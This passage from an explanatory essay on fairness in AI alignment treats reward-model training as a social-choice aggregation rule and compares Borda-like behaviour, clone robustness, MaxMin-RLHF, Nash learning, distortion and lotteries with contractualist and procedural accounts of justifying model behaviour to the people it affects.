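We can now add a close variant of each response, with slightly less detail than the original. The annotators divide over the variants of X and Y as before. The variant of Z also gains half as much warmth as it loses in detail, and everybody prefers it to Z. The sixty per cent prefer it because the extra warmth more than makes up for the lost detail, and the forty per cent prefer it because it has less detail. But if the variants are close enough to the originals, they barely change the fitted weights, and the model scores the variant of Z below Z.

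Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the problem to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, wide gaps between scores increase the training loss, which limits how far apart the model can score responses. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, use most of this limited separation, so the scores may not reflect a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

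Taking majority votes first doesn't solve this. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear method that uses only the majority verdicts must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution either. Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have a single hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights.

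These proofs show that bad cases exist, not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Complete agreement is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, as when a developer has responses judged for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One response could then score higher than another despite being worse on all three.

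They also suggest fixing this by choosing the comparisons more carefully. If the pairs evenly cover all the ways responses can differ, and the two responses in each pair are equally far apart, a linear reward model respects unanimity under their other assumptions. It can still go against consistent majority preferences. Ge and colleagues instead designed a replacement rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majority preferences.

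Dong and colleagues showed that a reward model loses less information about responses when it distinguishes more finely between them, but it can also expose more majority cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

### Near-duplicate responses

Because reward training behaves like the Borda rule, adding near-copies of a response can also change its results. Suppose the annotators in the ecstasy example see nine near-identical versions of the direct answer and split evenly between any two of them. Each version wins 51 per cent of its comparisons on average, and the answer with a warning wins 50.5 per cent. The direct answer now takes first place, although no annotator has changed their mind. This happens because nine in ten of the warning answer's comparisons are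 now with the direct answer, which is harder for it to beat than the refusal.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that standard reward training has this weakness even when the added response only approximately matches an existing one. The researchers illustrated this with descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which also played three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, art scored highest.

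This example was constructed with simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice. But developers have reason to check, because the number of versions of an answer depends on how they sampled responses, not on what people want.

The proposed remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other. A near-copy then mostly shares the original's weight. In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added, the first two weights fall to about 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. In the Paris experiment, scores trained with these weights stayed roughly the same when the copies were added.

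The remedy requires someone to define how similar two responses are. A computer might treat two refusals as duplicates if they differ only in whether they include a helpline number, though a worried parent might find them quite different. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen measure of similarity.

### Indifference, division and strength of feeling

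Two groups of annotators might compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. In the first group, nobody minds which they get, so they choose at random. In the second, half would find the blunt answer hurtful and the other half would find the gentle one patronising. Both groups split evenly, so if each person makes only one comparison, their records look the same and produce the same scores. Yet either answer would suit everyone in the first group and upset half of the second.

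Asking each person to compare a second, similar pair of responses would help tell the groups apart, because people who don't care would contradict themselves about half the time, while people with firm views would be consistent. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions, to recover how preferences vary across a population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can do much the same, and how long they take to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

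Collecting more judgements from each person doesn't help if the developer then pools them anonymously. Each InstructGPT annotator supplied several comparisons per prompt, but the Bradley–Terry loss adds up comparisons without regard to who made them. A developer that wants to protect particular groups, for instance with the caps on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, needs to estimate each person's or group's preferences separately.

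Pooling matters most when a decision means much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Suppose 80 per cent of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. For the other 20 per cent, that information may determine whether they can afford to go. Users choose the answer that mentions the grant in only a fifth of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

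More data of the same kind would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people choose whichever response they like better, even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot always show which response does more good on average. Like the rankings in Arrow's theorem, the comparisons leave out how strongly people feel.

Little is lost, however, when people's valuations vary randomly around a shared average, and by the same amount for every response, because the Borda ranking then normally matches the ranking by average value. Judgements about which of two summaries is clearer may fit that description, but the Pell Grant case fits it poorly because the disagreement follows income. Giving extra weight to strong feelings also carries a risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

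## Fairness as a well-chosen aggregation rule

Since preference training applies an aggregation rule anyway, some researchers argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately and disclose it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose using social choice theory to make that choice. They accept that stakeholders will give conflicting input and that somebody has to combine it. On this view, a process can be fair even to people whose preferences lose out, provided that the developer openly chooses a rule for properties it can defend instead of accepting whichever rule a statistical formula implies.

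Their paper includes an example of how much the choice matters. Twenty-three people rank three options:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each of the three options wins under a different well-known rule. Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs resolves a majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is A's win over B, so B comes first.

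Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to build a stated rule into training. A developer could ask a jury, instead of a single annotator, to rank each set of responses, combine the rankings with a published rule, and train the reward model on the result. The developer could also train a model to predict how people with particular characteristics would rate a response, simulate the ratings of a representative sample of everyone affected, and combine those ratings. Either way, the rule becomes a separate step that the developer can inspect and replace.

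They expect this to make systems fairer, because more people have a say, and more accurate, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They also expect more people to accept the result. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test these predictions.

### Three standards for one decision

Suppose 70 per cent of a model's users belong to one group and 30 per cent to another. Suppose also that the developer can choose between three responses and knows how satisfied each group would be with each one, on a scale from 0 to 10.

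| | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Nash product | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **7.3** | 5.0 | 1 |
| Z | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 4 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6** |

X has the highest average satisfaction, Y has the highest score for the worse-off group, and Z has the highest Nash product. The Nash product raises each group's score to the power of that group's share of the population and multiplies the results, so Z gets 8^0.7 × 4^0.3, or about 6.5.

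People can reasonably defend any of the three. The average gives every user's satisfaction the same weight. It is also supported by a theorem, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite for their own approach. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if a group's preferences obey the usual principles for choosing under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then those preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' satisfaction. But X leaves the minority with a score of 1 when nobody needs to fall below 6, and a member of the minority could fairly ask why the majority's last few points matter more than the minority's loss.

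The Nash product depends on proportional changes. Moving from Z to X raises the majority's satisfaction by a quarter and cuts the minority's by three quarters, which lowers the product even though the majority is larger. If the minority made up less than about 14 per cent of users, though, the Nash product would select X as well. The worst-off standard would still select Y if the minority were a single person, although everybody else would lose four points.

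These results also depend on how the developer compares satisfaction between groups. If one of the minority's points were worth two of the majority's, the minority's scores on the majority's scale would be 2 for X, 8 for Z and 12 for Y, and all three standards would choose Z. An advantage of the Nash product is that rescaling one group's scores doesn't change the winner. But the winner does depend on where zero lies. Adding ten points to every score makes X the narrow winner, even though the differences between responses stay the same.

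Rules that use only rankings can't make any of these distinctions. Seventy per cent of users rank the responses X, Z, Y and the rest rank them Y, Z, X, so majority voting and the Borda rule both choose X. Ordinary preference training would also choose X under ideal conditions.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds the worst-off standard into training. Comparison data often don't record which group an annotator belongs to, so the method infers the groups using expectation-maximisation, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating each annotator's group and refitting a separate reward model for each group. The language model then learns to raise the lowest of the groups' expected scores, with the usual penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

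They motivated the method with what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the gap, measured by a group's own reward model, between a language model trained for that group alone and one trained on everybody's pooled comparisons. In simplified form,

gap ≥ constant × distinctiveness of the group's preferences × (1 − the group's share of the population)

The constant depends on the training settings and the reward model's features. For equally distinctive groups, the last factor is 0.7 for a 30 per cent minority and 0.3 for a 70 per cent majority, so the guaranteed loss is larger for the minority. The result is a useful warning about pooled training, but "impossibility" is a strong word for it, because any single model, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, falls short of some group's ideal when the groups want different things. In the example above, Y leaves the majority four points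 worse off than its favourite would.

Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated the problem with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a dataset of film reviews. The majority preferred positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority preferred concise reviews and hardly cared whether they were positive. After training with a single reward model, GPT-2 produced text that was very positive but not concise. This failure was avoidable, because a review can be both short and positive. The researchers report that MaxMin-RLHF did better than existing methods with GPT-2 and with Tulu2-7B, a larger model that is still small by current standards. However, the worst-off standard is easy to apply when one group can gain without the other losing anything, so the film review experiment provides little evidence about cases like the choice between X and Y.

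More recent work treats protecting the worst-off as one setting among many. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the worst-off standard as a special case of their caps on harm. In the example, a developer could choose the response with the highest average among those that leave nobody below a floor. The developer would choose X with a floor of 1, Z with a floor of 4 and Y with a floor of 6. People would then argue about where to set the floor, which may be easier to do in public than arguing about formulas.

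Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. If the developer tells the algorithm to look for two groups, it may merge a small third group into one of them. The method will then protect the merged group's average, which hides the smaller group's dissatisfaction.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When majority preferences form a cycle, any rule that picks a single winner must go against some majority. A maximal lottery instead gives each response a probability, set so that no other response or mixture of responses would beat the lottery on average when people compare the two.

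Among the 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. To check this, suppose a rival always offers A. It ties when the lottery also draws A, wins by one vote when the lottery draws B (7/11 of the time) and loses by seven when it draws C (1/11 of the time), so its gains and losses cancel out. The same is true of a rival that always offers B or C. B gets most of the probability because its only defeat is by a single vote.

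Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole models. Its name refers to John Nash's work on equilibrium in games, not to the Nash product. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method predicts which of any two responses people would prefer, instead of giving each response a score. The language model then trains against versions of itself. The goal is a model whose responses people would prefer to those of any other model at least half the time. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as they do in RLHF.

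Another advantage of maximal lotteries over the Borda rule is that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the outcome, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. The lottery's randomness deals with inconsistent majorities but doesn't help a permanent minority. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the 70/30 example that response is X, so the minority would get its least favourite response every time.

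### How much satisfaction training can lose

Social choice theorists use a measure called distortion to compare rules that don't know how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted it to language models. For a given population,

distortion = highest average satisfaction any permitted model could achieve / average satisfaction the trained model achieves

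A method's overall distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations. A ratio of 1 means that training has lost nothing. In the 70/30 example, a method that chose Y would have a ratio of 7.3/6, or about 1.2.

Gölz and colleagues represent each person's satisfaction as a number between 0 and 1 and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately. The chance that someone prefers x to y is σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is again the logistic function, u(x) is that person's satisfaction with x, and η describes how reliably people choose the response they like better. If η is 5, someone who values two responses at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99 per cent of the time, while someone who values them at 0.6 and 0.4 picks it 73 per cent of the time. Such slips are more common when people don't much mind which response they get, so they reveal something about how strongly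 people feel. As η grows, people choose more consistently and their choices reveal less of this.

With unlimited comparisons, the results are as follows. The term o(1) stands for an amount that shrinks towards zero as η grows.

| | Model may change freely | Model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least (½ + o(1))η | at least (½ + o(1))η |
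| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))η | (½ + o(1))η |
| Standard reward learning | at least (1 − o(1))η, at most O(η²) | at least e^Ω(η), or no limit that depends on η |

The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee grows roughly as half of η, and Nash learning achieves it. When η is 5, this lower bound is about 2.5, so for some populations every method could deliver as little as 40 per cent of the best average satisfaction. When η is large and the model can change freely, standard reward learning has at least about twice the distortion of Nash learning. Its distortion grows no faster than the square of η.

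The difference is much larger when the model must stay close to its starting point, which is the realistic case. Training then depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and the worst-case loss of standard reward learning grows at least exponentially with η. If the developer's choice of one response in a pair depends on the other, this loss can exceed any limit based on η. Nash learning keeps its guarantee regardless of how the developer samples the pairs or how tightly the model is restricted.

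This is a strong argument for Nash learning if the aim is to protect average satisfaction in the worst case. It doesn't show that standard training usually performs badly, because real populations may be very different from the ones that produce these ratios. It also uses average satisfaction as the standard, so choosing X in the 70/30 example gets a perfect ratio of 1 even though it leaves the minority with almost nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses guarantees for separate groups.

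### Guarding against strategic answers

The choice of rule also affects how much people can gain by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe an annotator who honestly rates a response 3 out of 10 when two others rate it 6. The average is 5, but she can lower it to 4, closer to what she wants, by claiming a rating of 0. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 6 whether she answered 3 or 0. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that when there are more than two options, every reasonable voting rule that doesn't involve chance sometimes rewards dishonesty.

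One way around this is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then the developer acts on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the method also respects unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same preferences, the model follows them. If satisfaction depends on a weighted sum of measurable features, the developer can use a single model that has the same average effect on each person as the lottery, instead of drawing a new person for every conversation.

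In the 70/30 example, random dictatorship chooses X with 70 per cent probability and Y with 30 per cent. The majority's expected satisfaction is 8.8 and the minority's is 2.5. That is better for the minority than getting X every time, but worse than Z, which would give it 4. Random dictatorship never chooses Z, because a compromise that nobody ranks first can't win. It also lets extreme views win in proportion to their support. If one person in a thousand wants the model to help with violence, there is a one in a thousand chance of getting a model that does, unless the developer has ruled that out beforehand.

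### Lotteries and the strength of claims

Lotteries can also be defended on grounds of fairness, separately from the arguments about cycles and dishonesty. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is something a person is owed, not just something they want. If two patients have equal claims to the only dose of a medicine, and half a dose would cure neither, a lottery can give each an equal chance of getting it. If one claim is stronger, that patient should get a better chance, but the other should still get some chance.

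The abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, applies Broome's theory to AI and concludes that decision systems should include some randomness. Its reasons include the scale of AI systems and "algorithmic monoculture", the use of the same system by many decision-makers. A job applicant who narrowly loses out with one recruiter may succeed with the next. If every employer uses the same model, the applicant is rejected everywhere, so a claim that is only slightly weaker gets them nothing.

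Conitzer and colleagues argue that it may be unfair for a chatbot to always give the same answer to a controversial question, because any single answer leaves out considerations on one side. They also point out that language models already vary their responses at random.

Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to doubt Harsanyi's argument for the average. That argument relies on the usual principles for choosing under risk, which imply that tossing a coin between two equally good outcomes is no better than picking one. If fairness matters in itself, tossing a coin between the two patients is better, even though one of them will still go without.

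Lotteries work less well for some chatbot decisions, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If the model answers a dangerous question one time in ten, someone who asks it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting an answer, so the people who wanted a refusal don't receive their proportional share. The developer could avoid this problem by holding the lottery once and applying the result to everybody, but that brings back the uniformity criticised in the talk. Broome's theory also requires somebody to judge how strong each claim is, and a record of which response people preferred doesn't contain that information.

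### Choosing the rule

All of these rules have defensible properties, but they give different results. The main objection to treating fairness as the choice of a good rule is that this choice is itself a contested value judgement. A developer that picks the average sides with the majority in the dispute over X and Y, even if it makes the choice openly.

Putting the rule to a vote doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the two groups care only about this decision. For them, choosing the average standard means getting X, the Nash product Z, and the worst-off standard Y. Each standard therefore selects itself when the developer uses it to choose among the three. The developer would need a further rule to decide which standard should govern that choice, and a reason for using that rule.

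Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make the same point against democratic procedures. They explain the appeal of democracy in alignment as a response to uncertainty. If we knew which values were correct, we could justify a model's behaviour by pointing to them. Since reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether there are correct ones, supporters of democracy hope to justify the model's behaviour instead by giving everyone affected a say. But a democratic procedure already depends on values, such as equal votes or inclusive discussion, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. If nothing justifies the procedure, then nothing justifies its results. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, and say that it is a difficulty supporters must address rather than a conclusive argument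 against them.

Even giving every evaluator an equal vote is open to dispute. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a developer might want to give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who have influenced one another. They leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI.

A developer also can't avoid the problem by agreeing on a list of requirements and deriving the rule from them. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) studies procedures of this kind, including one that ranks the requirements and follows the first that settles the case, but somebody has to choose the ranking. The paper also proves that a set of requirements can determine the outcome of every case yet imply a rule whose decisions violate them. This happens when the requirements concern how a decision is made as well as what it is, and people care about both.

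### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that we can reject bad rules without agreeing on the best one. If a fourth response, W, gave the majority 7 and the minority 3, both groups would prefer Z, and the average, the Nash product and the worst-off standard would all rank Z higher. A rule that chose W would be hard to defend to anybody. Standard reward learning can make this kind of mistake, because a reward model with limited flexibility sometimes ranks responses against a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe this as failing a baseline requirement that every standard voting rule meets.

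This shows that the choice of rule is not arbitrary, and it gives developers a reason to replace a method that does badly on several counts. But it doesn't settle which of the remaining rules to use when the groups disagree, because none of X, Y and Z is better than another for both groups.

Another reply is that people can challenge a rule once the developer has stated it. A member of the minority who learns that the developer maximised the average can point to her group's score of 1 and propose a floor. If nobody has stated the rule, she may be unable to tell whether her group lost because of the rule, the sample of annotators or a fault in the training. An and Du suggest that the conditions studied in social choice theory can serve as an "audit vocabulary" for trained systems, so that outsiders can test whether a system treats people equally or rewards dishonest reports. They also warn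 that constraints built into training can fail without anyone noticing. Publishing a rule only discloses the developer's value judgement unless someone checks that the model follows the rule and someone has the power to make the developer respond to challenges. When both conditions are met, the first choice of rule matters less, because people can correct it.

The most promising reply is that people may agree on a rule while disagreeing about its results. A rule settles many questions, and someone in the minority on drug advice may be in the majority on political humour. Suppose everyone expects to be on the larger side 70 per cent of the time, with the same scores at stake as before. Each person's expected satisfaction is then 7.3 under the average standard, 6.8 under the Nash product and 6 under the worst-off standard. They could all sensibly agree to the average standard in advance, although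 some might prefer a safer rule to avoid occasionally scoring 1.

The agreement depends on different people losing on different questions. If the same 30 per cent are in the minority every time, they get 1 each time and have no reason to accept the rule. Some people will also judge a rule partly by its results. Abramowitz and Mattei give the example of a researcher who wants a conference to choose its best paper by counting first choices, but who would accept any method that chose her own paper.

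The regress affects every way of making a collective decision, including leaving it to the developer. A developer who declines to choose an aggregation rule still uses the one in its training formula, and that rule needs justifying as much as any other. So the objection is no reason to keep the rule unstated. But it does limit what a good rule can do for people who lose on every question. Their complaint is that the average gives their preferences so little weight, and telling them that the rule maximises average satisfaction doesn't answer it.

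## Fairness as reasons that everyone could accept

Someone who loses on every question might still accept the decisions if the developer could give her good reasons for them that didn't depend on her being outnumbered. Some philosophers think fairness requires such reasons when people disagree. On their view, a developer should choose principles it can justify to everyone the model affects, including people who would have preferred different ones.

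The philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind applied this view to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He doubts that preferences are a good guide to how a model should behave. Some people want things that harm them, and some want to control how others live or to see them suffer. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had few opportunities may ask for less than they deserve. A tenant who has never heard of notice periods won't object to an eviction letter that gives too little notice. A better rule for combining preferences wouldn't solve this, because it would still count malicious preferences and miss objections that people didn't know they could make.

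### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel gives two reasons why a developer shouldn't look for the correct moral theory and train the model to follow it. First, any existing theory is very unlikely to capture the whole truth about morality, since the main Western ones either have strongly counterintuitive implications or leave a lot undecided. Second, a developer that did find the truth probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one moral doctrine into a model would impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel warns that with powerful technologies this could become a form of domination. The second reason matters more, because it applies even if the developer has found the correct theory.

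Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could reasonably agree on as free and equal people. They don't have to set aside their other values, because they only need to agree on how AI should behave. They can also agree for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a nurse and a religious parent might both say that a model must never mislead a teenager about a drug dose. The nurse might say this because a mistake could kill, and the parent because he believes lying is a sin.

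Principles are also easier for the public to evaluate than training data because, as *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points out, people can understand a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

### Where agreement might come from

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles and thinks that developers could combine them.

A developer could start from what people already agree about. A model could follow the principles of justice accepted in the society where it is used, but some societies accept oppressive practices, and one model may operate in many countries with different principles. Gabriel therefore looks for a global consensus and considers human rights a promising candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. But the rights with the widest support, such as rights against violence,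 only rule out certain actions. Fewer people accept rights to goods such as health care, which would give a model more guidance about what to aim for. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

Another approach is to ask what people would choose if nobody could favour themselves. Rawls imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the landlord or the tenant might allow a model to draft an eviction letter, but not to misstate the law in it. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. He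 also expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a consumer service and a system with a public function.

The veil doesn't settle every dispute about aggregation, though. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the option with the highest average. In the earlier 70/30 example, that option is response X, which leaves the minority with a score of 1.

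Gabriel's remaining option is social choice. He is sceptical of systems that continuously add up people's preferences, for the reasons above and because of results such as Arrow's theorem. He is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on principles. Voting can produce the same paradoxes, but he thinks discussion can still help people find the strongest proposals.

Gabriel also says that a good process would give nobody an arbitrary advantage and would include the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. The resulting principles would be detailed, leave few gaps and last over time. The process would also allow for widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted many serious injustices. These aims can conflict, because more detailed principles give people more to disagree about, and a process that closely follows current opinion will repeat the mistakes in that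 opinion.

### Claims instead of intentions

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common accounts of what developers should align a model with: human intentions, and the qualities of being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that both are incomplete because they don't give enough guidance to systems that work in many domains and affect several people at once.

In the eviction letter example, the landlord intends to get the tenant out and the tenant intends to stay, so a developer that tells the model to follow people's intentions must still decide whose. Telling the model to be harmless takes some account of the tenant, but leaves open whether a lawful eviction counts as harm and when helping the landlord matters more than avoiding harm.

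More detailed instructions could fill these gaps, but they wouldn't answer the other objection. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither account takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different values. The letter isn't justified to the tenant just because the model did what her landlord wanted. It also isn't enough that the letter met the company's definition of "harmless", if the company wrote that definition without considering people like her.

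The paper's subtitle describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. If claims are what people are owed, as in Broome's theory, the landlord has no claim to a letter that frightens the tenant, however much he wants one. The tenant has a claim not to be misled about her rights, though she never asked the model for anything. Her claim not to lose her home because of a false statement is stronger than his claim to save an hour's work.

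Gabriel and Keeling conclude that developers should align models with principles produced by fair processes. If the people affected are owed a justification, and no single moral doctrine can provide one that they all accept, then the justification has to come from the fairness of the process. They expect these principles to vary with context and to reveal overlooked kinds of misalignment. For instance, a model that does exactly what its user asked could still be misaligned if the principle it follows ignores everyone else's claims. The account works only if people can tell which processes are fair, so it needs conditions that a developer could meet or fail.

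### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on these standards. The proposal is contractualist, meaning that the standards get their authority from an agreement reached under fair conditions.

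They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. Pooling preferences also conflates whether a response meets a particular norm with whether somebody likes it overall. An annotator might think one news summary more balanced and still prefer another because it flatters her own party. Her judgement about balance is useful for setting a standard, while her overall preference mostly shows which party she supports.

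Focusing on a role can make agreement easier. People with opposed politics can agree that a court interpreter should translate both sides accurately, because they know what an interpreter is for. Agreeing on how a general-purpose assistant should behave is harder, because people also disagree about its purpose.

If people can't agree on one standard for all AI, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for that system. These norms would promote mutual benefit and limit harm despite people's different values. This works best when a system mainly affects its own users. It works less well for political persuasion, because people who never use the system still live with the results of elections it influences. They are stakeholders too, and some of them will probably reject any rule that the users accept.

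### Deciding without a shared principle

Health services face a similar problem. An insurer or public health service can't pay for every treatment, so it must decide whose needs come first. Many people think that the sickest patients should have some priority and that money should do as much good as possible. But they share no principle for comparing a small benefit to a very ill patient with a large benefit to someone less ill. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way for decision-makers to justify such choices, which they called accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

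- Publicity: decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms that they can justify to one another.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone ensures that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions, whether through voluntary or public regulation.

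In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, De Fine Licht (2025) recommends similar principles for public bodies that use AI: publicity, inclusion, relevance and appeal. He applies his framework to a system that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to help decide who gets services such as training.

The four conditions could also apply to a dispute about political persuasion. Suppose a residents' group opposes a plan to close a road to cars, and asks a model to write a leaflet that argues only against the plan. Some people want the model to write the leaflet, because one-sided argument is a normal part of politics and the group can't afford a copywriter. Others want it to refuse, because anyone could use the same model to produce thousands of leaflets and make a small campaign look like a popular movement.

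To meet the publicity condition, the developer would have to publish its default and explain why it gave one of these arguments more weight. Saying it restricts political content "for safety" would not be enough, because the residents couldn't tell what danger the developer meant or whether their leaflet posed it.

Both arguments pass the relevance test. The developer could not justify a refusal by saying that its chief executive supports the road closure, or that the council is a valuable customer. Other commercial reasons are harder to judge. The residents have little reason to accept a rule just because it increases profits. But they might accept that the developer can't afford to check every request by hand, much as patients might accept that a hospital has a limited budget.

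Under the appeal condition, the residents could show that the model writes leaflets in favour of road closures but refuses to write leaflets against them. They could also bring evidence that refusals have not reduced fake campaigns. Someone with the power to change the default would need to consider this evidence. Enforcement means that the developer can't abandon the procedure when an appeal becomes inconvenient.

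Two developers could meet all four conditions and still choose different defaults, so the procedure has to justify the result, as it does in Rawls's fair bets. Here, though, the losers also get reasons. This gives them more than a vote would, because they learn which argument they have to answer and can return with new evidence. Reasons help less when people lose repeatedly because the decision-makers understand their arguments but weigh the values differently.

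### Whether agreement can guide a model

A common objection is that principles acceptable to everyone will be too vague to guide a model. In the leaflet dispute, for example, both sides could say that they were protecting democracy. Gabriel discusses a 2019 survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found convergence around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found substantial disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Some people, for instance, think that fairness only rules out biased systems, while others think that it also concerns who benefits from the technology. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to talk of an overlapping consensus on AI alignment.

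One reply is that agreement can still rule out bad options. De Fine Licht suggests first eliminating any option that is worse in some respect and better in none. For example, secretly writing a weak leaflet would protect voters no better than openly refusing, and it would also deceive the residents. When a word such as "fairness" is vague, decision-makers can also eliminate options that do worse on every plausible meaning of it. The model could still write the leaflet, with or without a label saying that AI produced it, or refuse. To choose among these options, de Fine Licht draws on a proposal by the philosophers Herlitz and Sadek, in which stakeholders discuss the reasons and then vote.

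Herlitz and Sadek reject choosing at random from the remaining options because it doesn't give the people affected a justification they could accept. Supporters of lotteries would say that an equal chance is a justification, as it may be for Broome's two patients. But choosing the leaflet policy by lottery would mean ignoring any evidence about whether labels or refusals protect voters.

Another reply follows from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' focus on roles, because people can agree on more detailed rules for a system with a narrower role. They might agree that an election authority's chatbot should never write campaign leaflets, but that a tool sold to campaigns may. The objection remains strong for general-purpose assistants. Shared principles can limit what they do, but many of their defaults will still depend on a procedure for settling disagreement.

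### Who counts as reasonable

Almost no principle is acceptable to everyone, so supporters of this view usually ask what reasonable people could accept. But a developer could call anyone who rejects its principles unreasonable, and then every principle would pass that test. Gabriel raises the related question of whether training data should exclude data from people who are clearly unethical or unreasonable.

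To avoid this circularity, the developer can define reasonableness without mentioning the principles in dispute. Following Rawls, it could count people as reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them when others do. Both sides in the leaflet dispute can meet this test. Someone who wants the model to help his own party and refuse its opponents fails it, because he wouldn't accept the same rule if it favoured the other side. The developer can reject his argument while still letting him vote, appeal and expect fair treatment from the model.

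This definition excludes fewer people, but the relevance condition can still burden some more than others. Suppose a parent opposes giving teenagers advice about drugs because her religion forbids it. To meet the condition, she must find an argument that people outside her faith could accept, while a secular parent can simply give his own reasons. She may also reject the idea that people should settle moral questions as free equals. The standard of reasonableness then needs its own justification, so the regress that Steingrüber and Baum describe arises here too. Such a process can be fair between people willing to treat one another as equals, but it is not neutral towards people who aren't.

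### Power and expertise

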